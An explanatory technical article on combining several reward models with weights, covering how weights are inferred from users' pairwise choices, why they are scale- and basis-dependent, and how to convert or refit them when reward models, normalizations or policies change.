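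Adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation, although rescaling the reward does not. Suppose two rewards both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so SAW weights them equally. If a developer adds 1 to every score of one reward, its coefficient falls from 0.2 to 0.067 and its share of the weight falls from 50% to 25%. The same shift would have no effect under GRPO or GDPO alone. SAW's sensitivity to shifts is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because their zero points are arbitrary.

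He and colleagues acknowledge the problem. When scores can be zero or negative, they first subtract the lowest possible score, which works for rewards with known bounds. For learned reward models without known bounds, they suggest using the lowest score in the batch or min-max normalization, but leave this for future work.

The gains from SAW were modest. Tool-calling accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two model sizes and both base methods. On a summarization task scored out of 20, the total rose from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO.

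Developers can still set fixed priorities, which SAW multiplies by its own changing weights. But if a developer gives harmlessness a priority of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, and at some point during training SAW's own weights are 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.8 for helpfulness, both products are 0.16. The policy then learns as if the developer had no preference between the two.

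## What is estimated when weights are inferred from a user's choices?

Fitting weights to a user's choices estimates each weight divided by the user's choice temperature, which measures how noisily the choices follow the weighted score. Turning these ratios into weights requires an extra rule, such as making the weights sum to one. The result also depends on the scale of the scores and on which responses the user compared.

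### Weights and choice temperature

Suppose a user compares two responses, and let dᵢ be the first response's score on reward i minus the second's. If the choices follow the weighted score with temperature τ, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(first over second) = σ( Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / τ )

A logistic regression of the choices on the score differences estimates the coefficients bᵢ = wᵢ/τ. This is the ambiguity between scale and noise again, since doubling τ and every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes it for crowdworkers of varying reliability and fixes the scale by convention. If the weights must sum to one, then

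τ = 1/Σⱼ bⱼ and wᵢ = bᵢ/Σⱼ bⱼ

Suppose the coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness are (2, 1) for one user and (1, 0.5) for another. If weights are normalized to sum to 1, both users have weights of (2/3, 1/3), but the first has a temperature of 1/3 and the second has a temperature of 2/3. In the running example, where A scores (4, 0), B (3, 2) and C (1, 3), both users are indifferent between A and B, but the first picks B over C 95% of the time and the second 82%. Under this convention, they have the same priorities and differ only in how consistently they choose.

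The choices would look the same if the first user cared twice as much about both qualities and the two users were equally noisy. The difference between these explanations doesn't matter when a system picks one user's highest-scoring response. But if a developer added the two users' rewards together, the coefficients (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) would give the more consistent user twice the influence.

The model also assumes that τ is the same for every comparison. Xing proves that if annotators' biases can differ from pair to pair, any set of reward scores can fit any choice probabilities, because the biases can make up the difference. Collecting more choices or adding a Bayesian prior doesn't solve this.

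Apparent noise in a user's choices may also come from a real conflict between priorities. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people with several strong priorities that can conflict. When forced to choose, such a person may answer arbitrarily, which a standard model would treat as noise. In the paper's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

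### Effects of scaling and of what the user compares

If the regression uses standardized scores, each score difference is divided by sᵢ, the spread of that reward, so the coefficient becomes sᵢbᵢ. Suppose the spreads are 1 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. The first user's coefficients change from (2, 1) to (2, 4), and the weights from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/3, 2/3). The predicted choices stay the same, but harmlessness now has the larger weight instead of helpfulness. This conversion is exact for a plain regression, but generally not for one with a prior or a penalty on large coefficients, because rescaling changes which coefficients count as large.

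The choices also can't show how much a user values a quality that never varied. If the responses in every pair are equally harmless, d₂ is always zero and b₂ drops out of the formula. If harmlessness always falls by exactly as much as helpfulness rises, the choices determine only b₁ − b₂. Coefficients (b₁, b₂) of (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 0) would then fit equally well, but they give helpfulness weights of 0.67, 0.6 and 1.

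Some priorities can't appear in case-by-case comparisons at all. For example, a person may want a decision rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately, but whether it does depends on what the rule does in other cases. Flanigan and Si show that the most strongly global priorities can't be detected from case-by-case comparisons, even if the developer knows they might exist.

### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

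*The Missing Coefficients* introduces Bayesian Pairwise Merging, a method from September 2026 that infers a user's weights and uses them to merge language models. It starts with a library of experts, which are copies of one model, each trained on a different reward. The method then works like this:

1. It standardizes each reward, using a mean and spread from a separate set of inputs.
2. For each comparison, it subtracts one response's standardized scores from the other's and divides all the differences by the largest one in absolute value.
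3. It combines the Bradley-Terry model with prior distributions for the weights and the temperature, which gives a posterior distribution over both.
4. It averages the weights over the posterior and uses the averages as the coefficients for merging the experts' parameters.

Step 2 keeps the ratios between the differences but discards their size. Differences of (0.2, −0.1) and (2, −1) both become (1, −0.5), so the method predicts the same choice probabilities for a trivial difference as for a large one. The break-even ratio of the weights stays the same for each pair, but τ no longer measures noise per standardized point. The step also makes the temperature τ essential, because the division keeps the weighted difference between −1 and 1. With τ fixed at 1, the predicted probabilities could only range from 27% to 73%.

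The weights have a symmetric Dirichlet prior, which covers vectors that sum to one and treats every reward alike. With no choices, the method therefore merges the experts equally. A concentration parameter sets how far the weights are likely to be from equal, and the researchers fixed it for each task before seeing any choices. The prior for τ is log-normal with a median of 2.

The researchers tested the method on radiology summaries, image captions and short stories, with 29, 21 and 16 rewards respectively. They used language models to simulate users with different preferences, such as an emergency doctor who wants the most urgent finding first. They kept only choices that stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped, which probably made the simulated users look more consistent than they were.

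The table shows how often the simulated users preferred the method's outputs after 100 comparisons. Every row except the second excludes ties and judgements that changed with the order of the responses.

| Compared with | Radiology | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge of the experts | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Equal merge, counting undecided cases as half a win | 76.5% | 71.9% | 58.6% |
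| Merge with maximum-likelihood weights (no priors) | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Adapted Spectral Souping (allows negative coefficients) | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| A model trained with DPO for each user | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

The method clearly beats an equal merge, so the choices supplied useful information. But simpler estimates of the weights produced better outputs on all three tasks. The advantage of the priors is that they make the estimated weights more stable. The researchers fitted the weights to three samples of 100 choices from each simulated user and summed the absolute differences between the resulting vectors. On radiology summaries, the sum averaged 0.47 with the priors and 0.81 without them. Even with the priors, about 23% of the total weight moved from some rewards to others when the weights were fitted to a different sample of the same user's choices.

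With 25 comparisons the figure was only 0.11, because the prior keeps every estimate close to equal weights when there are so few choices. The lower figure doesn't mean the estimates were better.

In a small test with human choices, one of the researchers compared image captions, once following the instructions for a children's picture book and once following those for a photography magazine. Under each set of instructions, the researcher preferred the model fitted to those choices in about 95% or more of decided cases. This shows that the method can pick up a strong difference in taste, though the researcher knew the hypothesis and was following a description rather than expressing a personal preference.

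The results also held for radiology libraries trained in other ways. At 100 comparisons, the method beat an equal merge 93.9% of the time with experts trained by RLOO, another reinforcement learning method, and 77.7% of the time with experts trained by DPO. At 500 comparisons, these rates rose to 97.7% and 90.3%. Each library was compared with its own equal merge, so these rates can't be used to rank the training methods. The researchers also trained two GRPO libraries with different random seeds but report no separate results for them.

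### How far do the choices narrow down the weights?

A posterior also gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. The researchers checked these ranges on simulated choices, where they knew the true coefficients. The 90% intervals for wᵢ/τ contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25.

These figures, though good, show little about what the method learned from the choices. Intervals from the prior alone, with no choices, contained the true value 89.8% and 89.9% of the time and were slightly narrower. The simulation drew its users from the same prior that the method assumes, so the prior was right by construction. Nobody knows the correct prior for real users. When the researchers doubled the concentration parameter in the fitted prior, so that it favored more equal weights than the simulated users had, coverage for the weights themselves fell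 to between 71% and 77%.

Across these simulations, which used up to 100 comparisons, the average interval for a weight was still 92% to 100% as wide as under the prior. One reason is that 29 weights that sum to one can vary in 28 independent directions, and 10 comparisons can directly inform at most 10 of them. The estimate depends on the prior in the other directions.

### Are inferred weights the right merging coefficients?

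The method uses the inferred reward weights as merging coefficients, but Rame and colleagues' proof for Rewarded Soups doesn't show that the best coefficients equal the weights. *The Missing Coefficients* therefore states this equality as an assumption. It needs this assumption to prove that the merged model becomes the best available one as the user makes more choices.

The researchers tested this on image captions. They scored 42 candidates (the 21 experts, their equal merge and 20 random merges) with the inferred weights, and chose the one with the highest average on half of the inputs. The chosen candidate was always a single expert, and on the other half of the inputs it scored higher than the method's own merge in 125 of 126 cases. So using the weights as merging coefficients generally doesn't maximize the weighted score they define.

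But a higher weighted score may not mean better outputs. On radiology summaries, the researchers compared the merge with a candidate chosen in a similar way. After 100 comparisons, the merge's win rate against an equal merge was 53.5 percentage points higher than the chosen candidate's. An expert trained on a single automatic metric may learn to exploit it, and merging may dilute the effect. Good outputs from a merge are therefore weak evidence that the inferred weights are accurate, although the two tests used different tasks and so don't prove that the same model can score lower and still be preferred.

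Applying the weights to reward scores is a more direct test. The researchers trained new radiology models on weighted sums of the 29 rewards, with weights inferred from 500 choices by a simulated ward clinician and a simulated emergency doctor. These two users preferred their own models to one trained with equal weights in 98% and 85% of decided cases, and to each other's models in at least 98%. So with enough choices, the weights captured real differences between these users. The users preferred their own models to the merged models in 59% and 49% of decided cases, which is too uncertain to show whether the weights work better for combining rewards or for merging models.

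### Learning the reward dimensions from many users

Bayesian Pairwise Merging starts with named rewards. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* instead presents PReF, which trains a neural network to learn shared base rewards from many users' choices. For a new user, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only the weights, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It selects the questions whose answers are hardest to predict from what is already known about the user. With 15 such questions, it did as well as with more than 40 random ones.

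In a test with 28 volunteers, PReF learned each person's weights from 15 choices. On another 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred its personalized answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The base rewards were learned from simulated users' choices, so they carried over to real people to some extent.

However, the base rewards are not unique. Suppose a system has learned helpfulness h and harmlessness m as its two base rewards. It could equally have learned their sum and difference, because

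2h + m = 1.5(h + m) + 0.5(h − m)

Weights of (2, 1) in the first version become (1.5, 0.5) in the second, and weights of (1, 2) become (1.5, −0.5). Every response keeps its total score for each user, so no set of choices could distinguish the two versions. In general, a developer can multiply the vector of base rewards by any invertible matrix and undo the effect by multiplying every user's weights by the inverse transpose. A weight therefore has no meaning without its set of base rewards, called a basis.

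PReF's penalty on large user weights is meant to fix their scale. The penalty can't fully determine the basis, because rotating the base rewards and the user weights together leaves the length of every user's weight vector unchanged.

To interpret the base rewards, the researchers gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each dimension and asked for a label. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble the traits they had used to create the simulated users. The labelled dimensions were principal components, the directions that explain the most variation in the data. These are a reasonable choice of basis, but different users or responses could produce different components and therefore different labels.

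*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also learns base rewards from many users, but it requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This rules out some changes of basis, including the sum-and-difference version above, which needs a negative weight, but it allows others. Suppose two users have weights of (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The system could instead use the two users' own rewards as the base rewards, which would make their weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each user would then appear to care about only one base reward, even though their preferences hadn't changed.

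LoRe also has no separate temperature for each user. The learned base rewards can absorb a temperature that everyone shares, but not temperature differences between users. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) warns that assuming the wrong temperature biases the scale of the recovered rewards. If the weights must sum to one, their scale is fixed, so the error changes their ratio instead.

Suppose the two users from earlier each compare all three pairs of A, B and C many times, and the base rewards are helpfulness and harmlessness, on a scale that suits the second user. The second user's weights are estimated correctly as (0.67, 0.33). The first user has the same priorities but is twice as consistent, and their weights are estimated as about (0.78, 0.22), because the model can only predict more decisive choices between B and C by moving weight to helpfulness.

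LoRe can still predict choices well. On PRISM, it correctly predicted 71.0% of new users' comparisons after fewer than four examples per user on average, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model shared by all users. This advantage depends on the setup. On simulated users with very diverse preferences, Bose and colleagues report 93.3% for LoRe and 86.4% for a shared model. On the same dataset, Lee and colleagues measured 88.6% for LoRe, 81.1% for PReF, 90.5% for a shared model and 95.1% for their own method, variational reward factorization. These accuracies cannot validate individual weights, because every equivalent basis predicts the same choices.

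### How one weight vector maps to another

If a system learns several reward dimensions from comparisons, a developer may later set the weights by hand. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) works out what those weights do to the true rewards. In its setting, annotators can prefer either option, call the two equal, or call them incomparable because each is better in some way. The chance that they call the options incomparable rises with the standard deviation of the score differences across the objectives.

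Under this model, the annotators' answers depend only on the sum of the score differences and on how much those differences vary across objectives. Any change to the rewards that preserves both can't be detected from the answers. Such changes are limited to swapping the objectives when there are two, but include a continuous family of rotations when there are three or more. The size of the conflict between objectives is also unknown, because the answers stay the same if the conflict is multiplied by a number and the annotators' sensitivity to conflict is divided by it.

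Let e be the vector of equal weights. Weights w on the learned rewards then have the same effect as these weights on the true rewards:

w′ = e + c·Uᵀ(w − e)

U is the unknown swap, rotation or reflection, and c is the annotators' true sensitivity to conflict divided by the value the developer assumed. If the weights are equal (w = e), the second term is zero, so they keep their effect whatever U and c are, but other weights generally don't. With two objectives and c = 0.5, weights of (0.8, 0.2) act like (0.65, 0.35), or like (0.35, 0.65) if the objectives are swapped.

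With three objectives the change can be worse. Suppose c = 1 and U is a half-turn around the direction of equal weights. Putting all the weight on the first learned objective then acts like putting weights of (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) on the true ones. The developer thinks the system is optimizing only the first objective, but it is lowering that objective to improve the other two.

The outcomes may still be efficient even when a system responds to its weights in the wrong direction. Drago and colleagues prove that, with three objectives and c at most 1, weights within a Euclidean distance of about 0.41 from equal weights still lead to policies on the true Pareto front. But under the half-turn above, weights of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) act like (0.17, 0.42, 0.42), so raising the first weight lowers the influence of the first objective.

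These results depend on the four possible answers, the assumed form of the annotators' noise, and rewards that are linear in known features. PReF and LoRe use ordinary two-way choices by users with different weights, so their ambiguities differ. A developer can avoid unknown rotations by training each reward model on a separate set of comparisons, with annotators who know which quality they are judging, but the scale of each model remains arbitrary.

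## Can inferred weights be reused for another user or model version?

A developer can reuse a user's inferred weights with a new reward model, after converting them, if the new scores are an affine change of the old ones. Otherwise the developer has to fit the weights again, preferably to the same user's original choices. Four kinds of change can affect the weights:

| Change | What breaks | What could carry over |
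|---|---|---|
| New reward model | The unit of each score, and often the ranking of responses | The weights, after conversion, if each new reward is an affine change of the old one |
| New normalization or reference set | The unit of each normalized score | The trade-off rate in raw points |
| New policy | The spread of the scores, and the kinds of response on offer | The weights, if the normalization keeps its old statistics |
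| New user | The preferences themselves | The reward models, the normalization and the fitting method |

No published study appears to test directly whether user weights transfer. The closest evidence comes from measurements of how much reward models disagree and an experiment that moved a different kind of personalization between model versions.

### A version change, step by step

Suppose a user's weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and a developer replaces both reward models. Each new helpfulness score is twice the old one, and each new harmlessness score is half the old one.

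If the developer reuses the weights unchanged, the effective weights on the old scores are 1.2 and 0.2, so the weights act like (0.86, 0.14) did before. To convert them, the developer divides each weight by its reward's factor, which gives 0.3 and 0.8, and then makes them sum to one, which gives (0.27, 0.73). These are the totals in the running example:

| Response | Old scores, (0.6, 0.4) | New scores, (0.6, 0.4) | New scores, (0.27, 0.73) |
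|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | **4.8** | 2.18 |
| B | **2.6** | 4.0 | **2.36** |
| C | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.64 |

The converted weights look like a change of mind, since harmlessness now has the larger number, but they select the same response as before.

Researchers who model consumer and travel choices are familiar with this situation. In *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, Hess (2026) gives the example of a travel model that switches from minutes to hours. The coefficient on time becomes 60 times as large, but the predictions stay the same, so it is still the same model. But Hess also warns that two models can imply the same trade-offs and still predict different choice probabilities.

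Making the converted weights sum to one divided every total by 1.1, so the developer must also divide the choice temperature by 1.1. If the old temperature was 0.2, the old system gave a 73% chance that the user would pick B over A. The converted weights give 73% with the corrected temperature and 71% with the old one. The unconverted weights give 2%.

### When no exact conversion exists

Conversion is exact when every new reward has the form

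new score = a · old score + b(x)

where a is positive and the same for every prompt. The constant b(x) can differ between prompts.

If the new helpfulness model ranks two responses in the opposite order from the old one, no such *a* exists, because multiplying by a positive number can't reverse an order.

A new version of a reward model can also keep the same ranking but change the spacing between scores at the extremes. Suppose the new helpfulness model matches the old one up to a score of 3, but adds only 0.2 for each old point above that. A's helpfulness falls from 4 to 3.2, while B and C keep their scores. The break-even ratio of weights between B and C is still 0.5, but the one between A and B rises from 2 to 10, so no single factor can correct the old weights for both comparisons.

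The new model may also mix dimensions. If annotators for the new helpfulness model also penalized harmful answers, its score might equal old helpfulness plus old harmlessness. To recover the old total of 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × harmlessness, the developer would need a weight of 0.6 on the new helpfulness score and −0.2 on harmlessness. A system that only accepts non-negative weights can no longer represent this user's preferences.

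The ratio of the spreads doesn't reveal any of these problems. The new helpfulness scores could vary twice as much as the old ones and still be unrelated to them. A developer should also plot new scores against old ones for the same responses, after subtracting each prompt's average from both.

If the relationship is only approximate, a regression of the old weighted total on the new scores gives the closest linear match. Suppose the new and old helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.7, harmlessness is an exact rescaling, and the two qualities are uncorrelated. The regression then gives weights of about (0.21, 0.79) instead of (0.27, 0.73), because the new helpfulness score tracks the old one poorly. The lower helpfulness weight makes sense if the old model measured helpfulness correctly. But if the new model measures it better, the regression preserves the old model's mistakes. Only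 the user's own choices can show which is the case.

### How much do reward models disagree?

Scale can differ a lot even between versions of one model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the ten were versions of the same Skywork model, built on the same base model. The spread of scores was about 3.5 in the original and 1.0 in version 0.2. If the update only rescaled the reward, a user with equal weights on this reward and an unchanged one would now get the trade-offs that weights of (0.23, 0.77) gave before. The ratio could be different for ordinary responses, because one-word answers are an unusual test.

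The ten models also ranked items differently. On a separate list of people, things and concepts, the average Kendall's tau between two models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means two models typically put about 78% of pairs in the same order, and conversion can't correct the other 22%. These models came from several developers and two families of base model, so successive versions of one model may produce more similar rankings.

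Retraining on identical data also changes the scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same settings on about 50,000 preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, or a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied across models, so the models' scores differed by more than a constant.

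Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as real disagreement about preferences. But a difference in scale alone would also make the gaps vary, so the result doesn't show how much of the disagreement a conversion could remove. Models trained fully separately might disagree more than these ten, which shared a frozen body and differed only in their final layer.

An older experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues gives clearer evidence that rankings change. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, but two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Some of those choices were probably between responses of nearly equal quality, but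 rescaling the rewards could not have produced the differences.

Changing the base model can alter what a reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and words about relationships lower. With 77,000 preference pairs, this gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. With about 100,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap largely closed, but the gaps between each of these models and a Qwen-based one did not. The test used one-word answers and covered only two kinds of value.

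Some qualities should be easier to carry over than others. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts directly, and the average rank correlation between two models was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.32 for integrity. Direct scoring is a different method from a trained reward model but has the same problem, so a developer might find that the conversion works for one weight in a vector and fails for another.

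Agreement between reward models can also depend on which responses they score. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares a reward model based on written rubrics with several neural reward models. For Gemma and Qwen, the rubric model agreed with the neural ones about as closely as they agreed with each other. For GPT-OSS, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45. So a conversion that looks accurate on one set of responses should be checked on others too.

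### A new normalization or reference set

If the reward models stay the same and only the normalization changes, the developer can usually convert the weights exactly. Suppose the old normalization divided reward i by sᵢ and the new one divides it by tᵢ. The new weights must be proportional to wᵢtᵢ/sᵢ, where wᵢ is the old weight.

In the earlier example, the reference set was changed from ordinary prompts to adversarial ones to test for harmful answers. This raised the harmlessness spread from 0.4 to 3 and left the helpfulness spread at 1. To preserve the same trade-off, weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness must be converted to 0.17 and 0.83. Without conversion, they would have the same effect as weights of 0.92 and 0.08 under the old normalization, and the user would lose most of the protection from harmful answers.

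No single conversion factor exists for ranks, or for rules that recompute the unit for each set of candidates.

If the developer standardizes the old and new reward models on the same stored responses, the user can keep (0.6, 0.4) after an affine change. The developer could also keep the units roughly constant by calibrating every version to the same ratings or anchors. *TIGER* (2026), a system that generates research ideas to suit a researcher's taste, calibrates its raw reward by multiplying it by a fitted positive number and adding a fitted constant. This kind of calibration can't change how a model ranks responses.

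### A new policy

The spread of a reward depends on the responses being scored as well as on the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance over the responses that a particular policy tends to produce. It shows that the same reward model can give widely different scores to one language model's responses and nearly identical scores to another's.

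Suppose a system standardizes scores over its policy's own responses. The old policy produces A, B and C equally often, so helpfulness and harmlessness both have a spread of 1.25. A new policy no longer produces C, a near-refusal, and produces A and B equally often. The helpfulness spread falls to 0.5 and the harmlessness spread to 1. The user's weights are still (0.6, 0.4), but the weight on one raw point of helpfulness rises from 1.5 to 3 times the weight on one raw point of harmlessness, and the system switches from preferring B to preferring A. If the new policy had dropped A instead of C, the ratio would have fallen to 0.75.

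Spreads can shift like this within a single training run. A study by He and colleagues tracked two rewards while training a model to call software tools, with fixed reward functions and equal weights. The correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, and its spread relative to its mean fell almost to zero. The format reward was only starting to improve then, and its relative spread stayed high for much longer. Normalization statistics from step 10 would therefore give different units from those at step 40.

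Keeping the old statistics preserves the trade-off rate but doesn't guarantee the old behaviour. If the developer trains from a new reference policy with a KL penalty, the weights only adjust that policy's initial odds. At (0.6, 0.4) and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.82. If the new reference policy produces A four times as often as B, the trained policy still produces it 3.3 times as often, even though B has the higher total. If a system uses the weights to merge models, as Bayesian Pairwise Merging does, new experts can change what a weight does even if every reward model stays the same.

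The reward models may also become less reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' scores for a policy's responses agreed less as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A user's old choices can't correct for this if they were only between the kinds of response the old policy produced.

### A new user

A developer can compare two users' weights if the reward models and normalization were the same for both, but one user's weights are not evidence about what the other wants. It is safest to compare trade-off rates, because the raw regression coefficients reflect both a user's priorities and how consistently the user chooses. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) describes the same difficulty for models of how people form social ties, where differences between groups' coefficients can reflect preferences, predictability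 or both.

This table adds a third user to the earlier pair who had the same priorities but different temperatures. The coefficients are for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| User | Coefficients | Trade-off rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 2 |
| 3 | (2, 0.5) | 4 |

Users 1 and 3 have the same coefficient for helpfulness but make different trade-offs. As Hess explains for travel costs, a factor that multiplies all of a person's sensitivities cancels from the ratio, while one that affects a single sensitivity does not.

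The trade-off rate can be very uncertain. If user 1's coefficients have independent standard errors of 0.5 and 0.4, the standard error of the rate is about 0.9, which is too large to reliably distinguish a rate of 2 from a rate of 3. The users also need similar amounts of data. Otherwise, a prior that favours equal weights could make two people with the same priorities look different.

Averaging weights from different reward models or normalizations gives a result with no consistent meaning. Suppose one user has weights of (0.6, 0.4) on the old reward models from the version change, and another has (0.27, 0.73) on the new ones. Both users make the same trade-offs and prefer B. Their average weights are (0.44, 0.56). On the old scores, this average gives a helpfulness-to-harmlessness ratio of 0.77, although both users' ratio on those scores is 1.5. On the new scores, it is equivalent to a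 ratio of 3.1 on the old scores, which selects A.

Even when two users' weights are on the same scale, their average depends on which scale that is. If their weights on the old scores are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), the average has a ratio of 0.67. If the developer converts both to the new scores before averaging, the result is equivalent to an old ratio of 0.80. The geometric mean of the two users' ratios is 0.61 in old units whichever scale the developer uses.

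### Refitting to the original choices

When a reward model changes, a developer who still has the user's comparisons can test the options directly:

1. Set aside some of the user's choices before fitting anything.
2. Score both responses in every comparison with the new reward models, and apply the new normalization.
3. Fit new weights and a new temperature to the remaining choices, with the same method and prior as before.
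4. Predict the choices set aside, using the old weights on the old scores, then the old, converted and refitted weights on the new scores, and finally equal weights.

The fitting step is routine. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* already re-estimates a user's weights from all available comparisons after each new answer.

The developer should measure both accuracy and the average log-probability of the user's choices, because an error in the temperature affects only the log-probability. The negative flip rate, the share of previously correct predictions that become wrong, is also useful because two systems can have the same accuracy but fail on different choices.

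| Result on the choices set aside | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Converted and refitted weights both match the old system | The change was close to affine |
| Refitted weights clearly beat converted ones | The change was not affine, or the old weights were poor estimates |
| Both do worse than the old system | The new reward models miss something that mattered to this user |

Many comparisons can't help distinguish between sets of positive weights, because one response is better on every dimension and all such weights predict the same choice. The developer should therefore report separate results for pairs where the rewards conflict. These pairs are also harder because the responses are often close in overall quality, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models match human ratings less well when responses are of similar quality.

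One user rarely supplies enough data for a firm answer. With 20 choices set aside for testing and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the developer will usually have to pool results from many users. Old choices also can't show whether the user's priorities have changed, or how the user would judge responses unlike those the old policy generated. A few new comparisons would help answer both questions.

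*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of reuse and refitting. The experiment used personal adapters, which a phone trains on its user's history. Nineteen users each had an adapter that predicted which of 15 tags they would give a film. The researchers then replaced the underlying 4-billion-parameter language model with a later version with the same architecture.

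| After the update | Accuracy | Previously correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (Before the update) | 58.9% | – |
| Old adapter, copied unchanged | 51.6% | 23% |
| New adapter trained on the user's stored films and tags | 58.3% | 17% |
| New adapter trained to imitate the old system on stored films | 58.1% | 13% |
| No personalization | 44.5% | 37% |

Copying the adapter lost about half the benefit of personalization, and retraining recovered nearly all of it. The loss would probably be a different size for a weight vector, which has only a handful of numbers and can sometimes be converted exactly, while an adapter has millions of parameters that depend on the model's internal workings. But the experiment shows that a personal setting can load without errors and still help a little, yet be much worse than a refitted one.

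A developer who has the responses but not the user's choices could use the imitation method. They would use the old reward models and weights to predict a probability for each pair, then fit new weights to those probabilities. In three larger model upgrades, Chen and colleagues found that imitating the old system's full probabilities gave accuracies 1.8 to 3.3 points higher than imitating only its top answer. However, imitation tends to preserve the old system's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

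### What to store with a weight vector

To convert, compare or refit a user's weights later, a developer needs these records:

- **The reward models:** their exact versions, the instructions and input format they used, and any transformation of their scores.
- **The normalization:** the formula, its means and spreads, the reference responses themselves, and the policy that wrote them.
- **The use of the weights:** whether they multiplied scores, log-probabilities or parameter changes, at what stage, and with what β.
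- **The fit:** the coefficients before they were made to sum to one, the temperature, the prior and the uncertainty.
- **The comparisons:** each prompt, both responses, the user's choice, its date, and the old reward models' scores.

The old scores are easy to overlook, but a developer who has deleted the old reward models can't estimate a conversion factor without them, even if every response was saved.

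A written description of the user's preferences is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on any scale. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) tests this by giving written summaries of users' preferences to language models other than the one that wrote them. But a summary such as "wants direct answers, but with safety warnings" doesn't include a trade-off rate, and each model may interpret it differently.

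Keeping all this reduces the user's privacy, since a person's choices can reveal a lot about them. Chen and colleagues point out that storing labels just for future retraining conflicts with the principle of keeping as little personal data as possible. A developer could delete the choices and rely on imitation, but would have no independent way to check whether the new weights still suit the user.

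## Can a weight be read as a stable rating of importance?

We can read a weight as a stable rating of importance only if the score it multiplies keeps a fixed range. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways, have argued about this since the 1970s. Their examples are mostly apartments, cars and power plants, but they combine scores with the same weighted sum that developers use for reward models.

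### Weights as scaling constants

Decision analysts call the weighted sum an additive value function. In the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for British civil servants, scores usually run from 0 for the worst level of a criterion to 100 for the best, so a criterion gets the whole scale even if its best and worst levels are almost the same. The weights must correct for this, which is why analysts call them scaling constants.

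Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, give the example of someone choosing an apartment who values a $20 cut in rent as much as a 10-mile shorter commute. On the normalized scales, $20 is 10 points and 10 miles is 50 points, so rent needs five times the weight of distance for the two changes to count equally. If the nearest and farthest apartments had been 5 and 15 miles from work, 10 miles would have been 100 points, and rent would have needed ten times the weight, even though the person felt the same about rent and driving.

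### The range principle

Suppose each point on reward i is worth kᵢ to a user, and the scores under consideration span a range Rᵢ from lowest to highest. Min-max normalization gives vᵢ = (rᵢ − minᵢ)/Rᵢ, so each raw score is rᵢ = Rᵢvᵢ + minᵢ. The user's total is then

Σᵢ kᵢrᵢ = Σᵢ kᵢRᵢvᵢ + a constant

The constant is the same for every response. To preserve the user's preferences, the weights on the normalized scores must therefore be proportional to kᵢRᵢ:

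wᵢ = kᵢRᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼRⱼ

Under the range principle, the weight on a normalized score must be proportional to the value of one raw point times the dimension's range. If a raw point is worth the same on two dimensions and both ranges are 10, the weights are (0.5, 0.5). If the first range shrinks to 2, the products are 2 and 10, and the weights must become (0.17, 0.83), even though the user still values a raw point equally on both dimensions. If the developer kept equal weights on the newly normalized scores, one raw point on the first dimension would offset five on the second.

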